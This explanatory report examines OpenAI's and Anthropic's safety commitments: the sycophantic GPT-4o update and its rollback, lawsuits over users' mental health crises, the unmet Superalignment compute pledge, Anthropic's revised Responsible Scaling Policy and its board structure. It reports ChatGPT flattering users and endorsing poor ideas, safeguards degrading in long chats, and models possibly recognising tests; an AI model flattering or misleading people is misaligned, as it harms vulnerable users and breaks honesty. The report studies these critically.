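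Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had sensed a problem, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, though the review would then have missed a concern that OpenAI's own specialists were discussing. OpenAI admits that it knew about the testers' doubts but launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it called "the wrong call".

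### How OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

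OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published its fuller account on May 2. Willison (2025) had found the first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the fuller account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

OpenAI also changed its release rules. Problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability can now block a launch, even if the company can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. It promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. But OpenAI both wrote these rules and enforces them. The best evidence that they work would be an update that test users liked but OpenAI held back because its testers had doubts.

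The restored version, the March update known as GG, had problems too. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The company told the public that the restored version was more balanced, which was true compared with HH.

### Harm to vulnerable users

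The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users, which would be 560,000 people out of 800 million. Another 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million people, seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Many of them may have had these problems before they used ChatGPT. In an earlier study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users fared worst on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but the result should worry a company that treats frequent use as a sign of success.

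The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and says that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). After the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

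In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking by any means, because longer conversations bring in training data and paying subscribers. Eight more states sued on October 14. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, and they want courts to order changes to the product. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. In August it introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stricter safeguards, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes.

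OpenAI faces around 80 injury and state lawsuits, according to *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. California's Judicial Council combined several cases over GPT-4o in one San Francisco court, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Neither step decided whether ChatGPT was to blame.

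Florida's claim that OpenAI set out to manipulate people goes further than the evidence from employees, who said the company trusted its metrics more than its testers' judgment. But the state may not need to prove that OpenAI planned to manipulate anyone, because under the legal test quoted in its complaint, a practice can be unfair if it offends public policy and substantially injures consumers. A separate investigation led by New York and California may reveal more about what managers knew. New York has subpoenaed documents on user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

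### The pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The Superalignment team never got close to 20 percent, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's leaders set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune's questions. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Florida's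 complaint takes that figure from the same article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The wording of the pledge left OpenAI a possible defence, because it covered only a fifth of the computing the company had already secured. Many people understood it as a fifth of everything, and *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece by Shapira from the same month, described it as 20 percent of the company's computing resources. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and went on to use 1,000 units over the next four years, a fifth of everything would be 200 units, but a fifth of what it had already secured would be only 20, or 2 percent of the total. OpenAI could also have given the team very little in the first year and promised to catch up later.

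OpenAI never had to make up the shortfall in the computing power it had pledged to its Superalignment team. In May 2024, less than a year into the four-year pledge, it dissolved the team after both leaders resigned and moved the work into other research groups, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman and Kahn (2024). The company could argue that safety research elsewhere counted towards the pledge, but outsiders would need its computing records to check. Altman has since told The New Yorker that OpenAI will run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which doesn't commit it to any particular amount of computing power.

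By the standard in the first section, managers overrode the pledge as most people understood it, though they could do so without deciding to abandon it. Each time the team asked for more chips, someone could weigh its request against the needs of a product that had a launch date and paying customers. Any single refusal might have been reasonable, and nobody had to defend the refusals as a whole.

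### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman said in 2024 that he considered advertising a last resort for OpenAI and found the combination of ads and AI unsettling. He allowed for an exception if ads were the only way to give everyone access to good AI. He did not promise to avoid ads, and he could decide for himself when the company had run out of alternatives.

By late 2025 OpenAI was planning to put ads in ChatGPT. The chatbot was hugely popular, but the company still made no profit, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, and had computing bills to pay. In December Altman declared a "code red" and postponed the ads so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* attributes the urgency partly to Google, whose Gemini assistant had grown from 450 million to 650 million monthly users between July and October.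 Competition thus delayed the ads, even as OpenAI's need for money made them more attractive. The company began showing them in early 2026, and by November it was describing advertising as a fast-growing business.

Ads give OpenAI a more direct reason than subscriptions do to want people to keep talking. Suppose each chat costs the company 1 cent to run. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves it with $19.50 after 50 chats but only $15 after 500. If a free user sees ads worth 2 cents per chat, OpenAI earns 50 cents after costs from 50 chats and $5 from 500. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because people who use ChatGPT a lot are also more likely to keep their subscriptions.

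### Reports of shortened safety testing

Florida's complaint also covers the first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024. It alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before Google released a rival model and left one week for safety tests that should have taken months. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said in 2024 that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it hadn't cut corners.

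In autumn 2024, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that staff thought the company had released its o1 model too early. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

Automation could well explain much of the time saved, and a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. But the flattery episode that same month shows the limits of that answer, because OpenAI's standard evaluations missed a problem that people noticed when they spent time talking to the model. The safety committee's two formal requests for delay show that testing can still delay a launch at OpenAI. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may establish whether the company's precautions are adequate now.

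### How a measured goal wins

It makes sense for OpenAI to measure daily or weekly use. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, told the Times that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people also return to a chatbot because it flatters them or because they have come to depend on it, and the return rate doesn't distinguish these reasons from usefulness.

Harm to a small minority is also much harder to detect than a change in everyone's habits. Suppose OpenAI gives an old and a new version of ChatGPT to 100,000 people each. If 50 percent of the first group and 51 percent of the second return every day, the new version has 1,000 more returning users, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Suppose the new version also raises the share of people with signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from 0.07 to 0.077 percent. The second group would then have 77 such people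 instead of 70, a difference that often arises by chance. Among 800 million users, the same increase would affect 56,000 more people.

OpenAI would need more than two million people in each group to detect that increase reliably. It had enough users for such a test, but in the spring of 2025 its investigators were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Dependence on a chatbot can also take months to develop, and by then a company has long since picked the winner of an A/B test.

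So a manager could approve the flattering update with good intentions and supporting data, but the company is still responsible for what it chose to measure. OpenAI employees had already debated the risks of Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, in 2020, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

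### Whether OpenAI corrected its mistake

In OpenAI's defense, it noticed the problem within days, reversed the update and explained the mistake in unusual detail. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery affects the whole industry and that fully solving it would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, is better evidence than the apology. It flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. Some users disliked the change and said they had lost a friend, so OpenAI lost some goodwill by releasing a safer product.

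That October, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He declared a "Code Orange" and set goals that included raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions. Users would soon be able to choose a friendlier personality, and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

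These changes don't prove that OpenAI gave up on safety. It had added break reminders and alerts for parents, and adults may reasonably want a warmer chatbot. But its quickest correction came when users hated the result, and user complaints are a poor defence against a chatbot that harms people in ways they enjoy. HH's flattery was so crude that people mocked it, while GG's milder flattery drew fewer complaints and stayed.

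OpenAI's new research on distress could help more, because it gives managers a measure of distress to weigh against daily use. It would help more only if a bad result could stop a launch, or if whoever has to meet the growth target also had to keep measured distress low.

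## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and dropped in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a rule under which a bad test result could stop it from launching a model or training the next one. The rule was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first published safety framework of its kind from a frontier developer. Anthropic never paused under the rule, and it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

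### How the 2023 policy worked

The RSP was a set of conditional promises. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away.

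In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Mowshowitz quotes the original text in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic hoped that a promise made early would act as a "forcing function" inside the company. Suppose, hypothetically, that a launch is worth $100 million a month. Security engineers would usually lose to product teams in the competition for staff if the company could launch without a missing safeguard. But if the promise delays the launch until the safeguard is ready, finishing it a month sooner earns the company $100 million, so the sales team wants it finished too.

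*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a milder version of this idea. Holden Karnofsky helped METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop such policies in 2023, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. He thought companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set in public, even if nobody could force them to meet it. Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI foundation's board, was also hopeful in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He expected policies like Anthropic's to make a pause more likely if protective measures came too slowly, but did not consider them a substitute for regulation.

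### What the promise achieved

The clearest success was a set of classifiers, AI models that scan users' questions and Claude's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritized them largely because of the RSP. Many departments then had to cooperate. Engineers built the classifiers into Anthropic's products and kept them cheap to run, while other staff persuaded partner companies to use them and dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something like the RSP, though he is unsure it was worth all the effort. Karnofsky led the campaign to replace the old policy, so his praise for it is fairly credible.

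Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it wasn't certain that its model had crossed the threshold. By the standard in the first section, this part of the policy held, but keeping it required only a modest sacrifice. Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable.

The policy also spread to other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic. Some of them also introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons. This is some of the better evidence for a race to the top, because classifiers cost money and annoy customers. But no company has paused because of such a framework, so the most expensive commitment, the pause itself, has not been tested.

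### Changes before 2026

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it dropped the promise.

| Date | Version | Changes that loosened the policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | 2.0 | Full tests every six months instead of three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now led to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards. A wider exception for when rivals were careless. |
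| March 31, 2025 | 2.1 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reached the current one. |
| May 14, 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Earlier, the only insiders it excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. |

Anthropic had a reason for each change. It found, for instance, that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In 2024 it admitted on its page of policy updates that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

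The May 2025 change looks worse because Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard later that month. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past its filters. That is plausible, but a company that weakens a standard just before it has to meet it can't expect outsiders to trust its reasons without evidence. Mowshowitz complains that the requirements changed "when inconvenient".

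After three revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with its central promise, that the company would not train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. By then, Karnofsky had been pushing for three months to replace it.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its recommendations and its own plans differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic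 itself plans to research better security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade itself on them in public. In February it set a target of January 1, 2027 for building an internal method of finding ways around its weapons filters. The method was meant to match the work of all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on October 6, nearly three months early. Setting public goals seems to help Anthropic complete safety work, though it chooses the goals itself and had called this one achievable when it set it.

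Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, and the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released. If Anthropic argues that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to get governments to act. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misaligned AI in numbered claims and lists weaknesses in it, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

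Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion, but they can't block a release.

Appendix A contains the promises that depend on competitors:

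- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
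- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic published four more versions by July. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause even when Appendix A doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

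The threshold for automated AI research proved hardest to define. Version 3.1 set it at the point where AI's help doubled the pace of AI progress. Suppose the effective scale of AI models normally grows 9-fold in a year. Doubling the pace would then mean two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth. But if growth would otherwise have slowed to 3-fold, AI tools that restored it to 9-fold would also have doubled the pace. Version 3.4, from July 8, excludes this case by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much.

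Version 3.4 also narrowed the right to see complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading. In exchange, the company must disclose each redaction. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

### A dangerous model under the old and new rules

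Suppose that in March Anthropic finishes a model that could double the pace of AI progress, but its defences against state-backed thieves won't be ready until September.

Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy to require such defences at this level. Anthropic would therefore have had to hold the model back for six months and stop training stronger ones. It could have avoided this if a rival had reached the same level, or was about to, with weaker safeguards, but it would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Its board could also have rewritten the policy.

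Under the new policy, Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 safeguards, work on its Roadmap and publish an analysis of the model's risks. It would have to wait only if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were safe. Otherwise it could release the model in March. If its case relied heavily on the risks other companies were already creating, the board and the trust would have to approve.

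The two policies differ most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it admits will often be the case. If it thought there was a 70 percent chance that no rival was close, it would have had to wait under the old policy, because it would have had no good grounds for an exception. It could go ahead under the new one, because 70 percent is hardly "clear evidence". The promise to match careful competitors also no longer applies if even one careless competitor has a comparable model.

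On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, since it could have used the uncertainty to stay silent. But the policy requires outside review only for reports on models that have themselves crossed the threshold, so Anthropic can declare that it has met the threshold without yet having to get an outside review.

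On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The old policy would have required something similar, and more, if safeguards were lagging. This pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can decide when to end it.

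### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

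Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

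A single company may also be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky adds that the promise distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a ruinous pause, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. If admitting danger hurts a company, the company has a reason not to look very hard for it. This seems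 to be the best argument for changing the policy, and it would hold even if every competitor were careful.

### Whether a lone pause makes things worse

The effect of a pause on the total risk depends on how rivals respond. If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6 percent. If one pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to 7.8 percent. The pause increases the total risk only if the loss of that company's research and influence raises each rival's risk above about 2.5 percent. If the company's model is more advanced and carries a 4 percent risk, each rival's risk would have to rise above 3 percent. So the argument against pausing gets weaker as a company takes the lead and its models become the most dangerous.

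Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that a company which paused without convincing evidence would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money. He also thinks a company that is winning can argue for a general slowdown more credibly than one that has dropped out. Williams and Freund, however, think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. The economic models discussed earlier give different predictions of how far rivals would slow down, and no frontier developer has paused for long enough to show which is right.

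The pause in November is a small test of Anthropic's argument, made nine months earlier, that it could not promise to pause alone. Anthropic called the pause voluntary and unilateral. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A company that only withholds releases can keep training models and using them in its own research, so it gives up revenue but not necessarily its technical lead. Anthropic can apparently accept some kinds of delay, and it could have promised those in February.

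The argument could also excuse almost anything. Each of the five developers can truthfully say that about four fifths of the danger would remain if it alone stopped, and if they all reason this way, nobody stops. Any expensive safeguard puts a company behind its rivals to some degree, so a company could use the same reasoning to drop its weapons filters. Anthropic has kept its filters, and its policy commits it to maintaining them whatever others do. But the policy gives no general rule for how much of a lead the company should sacrifice to keep a safeguard.

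### Whether Anthropic could have foreseen this

The problem was well known in 2023. METR asked in its first post on such policies what would happen if they slowed down careful companies while "others rush forward", and it recommended an exception for that case. Anthropic included only a narrow exception, which, according to Williams and Freund, let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic added the broader exception for careless rivals in October 2024.

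Anthropic has also written that it expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped governments would have recognised the danger by then. That hope was not absurd in 2023, but a company that knew its promise depended on governments should have said so in the promise. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic later, says that disappointment with governments was not new by 2026 and that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws.

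Critics object most that Anthropic let people believe its promise was binding. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, told a sceptic that the conditions under which it committed to pausing were "very clear", and accused the sceptic of not reading the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. This impression helped Anthropic to recruit people who worried about AI and to answer its critics. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that he and others showed "pretty poor judgement" in presenting the commitments as ironclad, though he thinks the new policy is better.

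Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise, but he insists that it still broke a promise and should now speak of intentions rather than commitments. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. By early December, the November pause had lasted less than a week, too short to show whether he was wrong.

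Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, first took a negative view of Anthropic's decision but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise openly, and they prefer the last. They value the Risk Reports but note that Anthropic still mostly assesses itself. They suggest it could also have made more promises that it was able to keep, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability.

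Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it doesn't repair the damage to Anthropic's other promises. Anthropic's change counts as revising the safeguard under the standard in the first section.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their own safety policies depend on rivals before Anthropic's rewrite.

| Policy | What rivals have to do | What the company may or must do |
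|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards if it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Be far behind, or all have strong safeguards | Must delay until it can make a strong safety case, or until it matches them |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Release a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, it says so publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival |
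| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | May decide not to adopt the protections it recommends |

OpenAI's clause is the most precise of those that let a company relax its safeguards. If a rival's safeguards rated 5 out of 10 and OpenAI's rated 9, OpenAI could drop to 6 but not to 4. But the clause ties the minimum to the least careful company with a dangerous model, and OpenAI decides whether the overall risk has increased. Google DeepMind's clause sets no minimum. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they protect society only if everyone adopts them.

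Anthropic's current clause is weaker in practice than the others, though it sounds stricter because it requires delays instead of permitting exceptions. Anthropic has no duty to wait unless it has good evidence about its rivals.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of a voluntary safety policy into a legal duty. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether it is following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

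The law doesn't require a company to promise a pause or stop it from withdrawing such a promise. Anthropic could lawfully drop its promise in February by publishing the new text with an explanation, as it did. It also meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so California can't simply treat every line of the RSP as binding. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity and the risk of repeated violations are probably stronger deterrents.

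The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An official code of practice sets out how they can comply. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to write a safety framework, give regulators access to it, and proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The last commitment resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise, although each company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

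Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. Rivals that sell there face the same rules, so a company that delays a European launch to comply has less reason to fear losing customers to a careless competitor.

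## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic can rewrite its own safety policy, so it matters a lot who sits on its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. But when Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, its founders received a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who can say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. If the founders and the trustees disagree, the outcome may depend on one of the seven board seats.

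### Who the trustees are

Four of the trust's five seats were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October.

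*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. A trustee could therefore stay for a decade and come to feel responsible for the company, but one who annoys the others might last only a year.

Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when it announced Bernanke's appointment. A trustee with $10 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a delayed launch cut the share price by 5 percent, and might find reasons to doubt that the delay was necessary. OpenAI's foundation faces a version of this problem because it owns shares in OpenAI.

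But trustees can still hope for a job at Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would make their independence more credible.

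None of the four trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that first among the expertise it wants. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston, a business ethics professor, worried that the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI, though he acknowledged that Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Trustees need to recognise when management's account of a test is too optimistic, even if they couldn't run the test themselves. They could easily use the empty fifth position to add someone who can do this.

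### How long the trust took to fill its board seats

Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027. It announced that the trust had reached a majority on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became a director. But Jay Kreps, whom the trust had appointed about two years earlier, left the board on May 22. By Kingston's count, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders.

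*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, reports that the seat was still empty in October. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so for more than four months he could have decided any vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three. Anthropic may simply have struggled to find someone suitable, since many qualified people work for its customers or competitors. But the trustees had the right to a majority and went without one while the company prepared its listing.

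### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), an amended prospectus, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" that separates the right to a share of the profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
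| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class T and Class F shares carry votes for different directors. The founders' 50.1 percent lets them choose the directors whom shareholders elect, but not vote on the trust's directors.

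News reports disagree about how many directors the trust controls. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust appoints four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three. Ortutay counts three directors from the trust, three from the shareholders and a seventh whom the trust nominates. The board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to the seventh director's appointment or removal.

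Both counts are right, because the trust elects four directors but can choose only three of them freely. The trustees and the committee have to agree on the fourth, who holds the seventh seat. NPR's count shows who has the formal majority, but Ortutay's is the better guide to what would happen in a serious dispute between the trustees and the founders.

The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee. The trust's power over the board thus allows a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

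### A dispute over three months of testing

Suppose Anthropic's management wants to release a new model in March, but the trustees want three more months of tests.

The trustees can't order the tests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice, and the Responsible Scaling Policy lets them request an outside review. They also have a veto if the case for releasing the model rests heavily on the risks that rivals already create. Management could avoid that veto by arguing that the model is safe in its own right.

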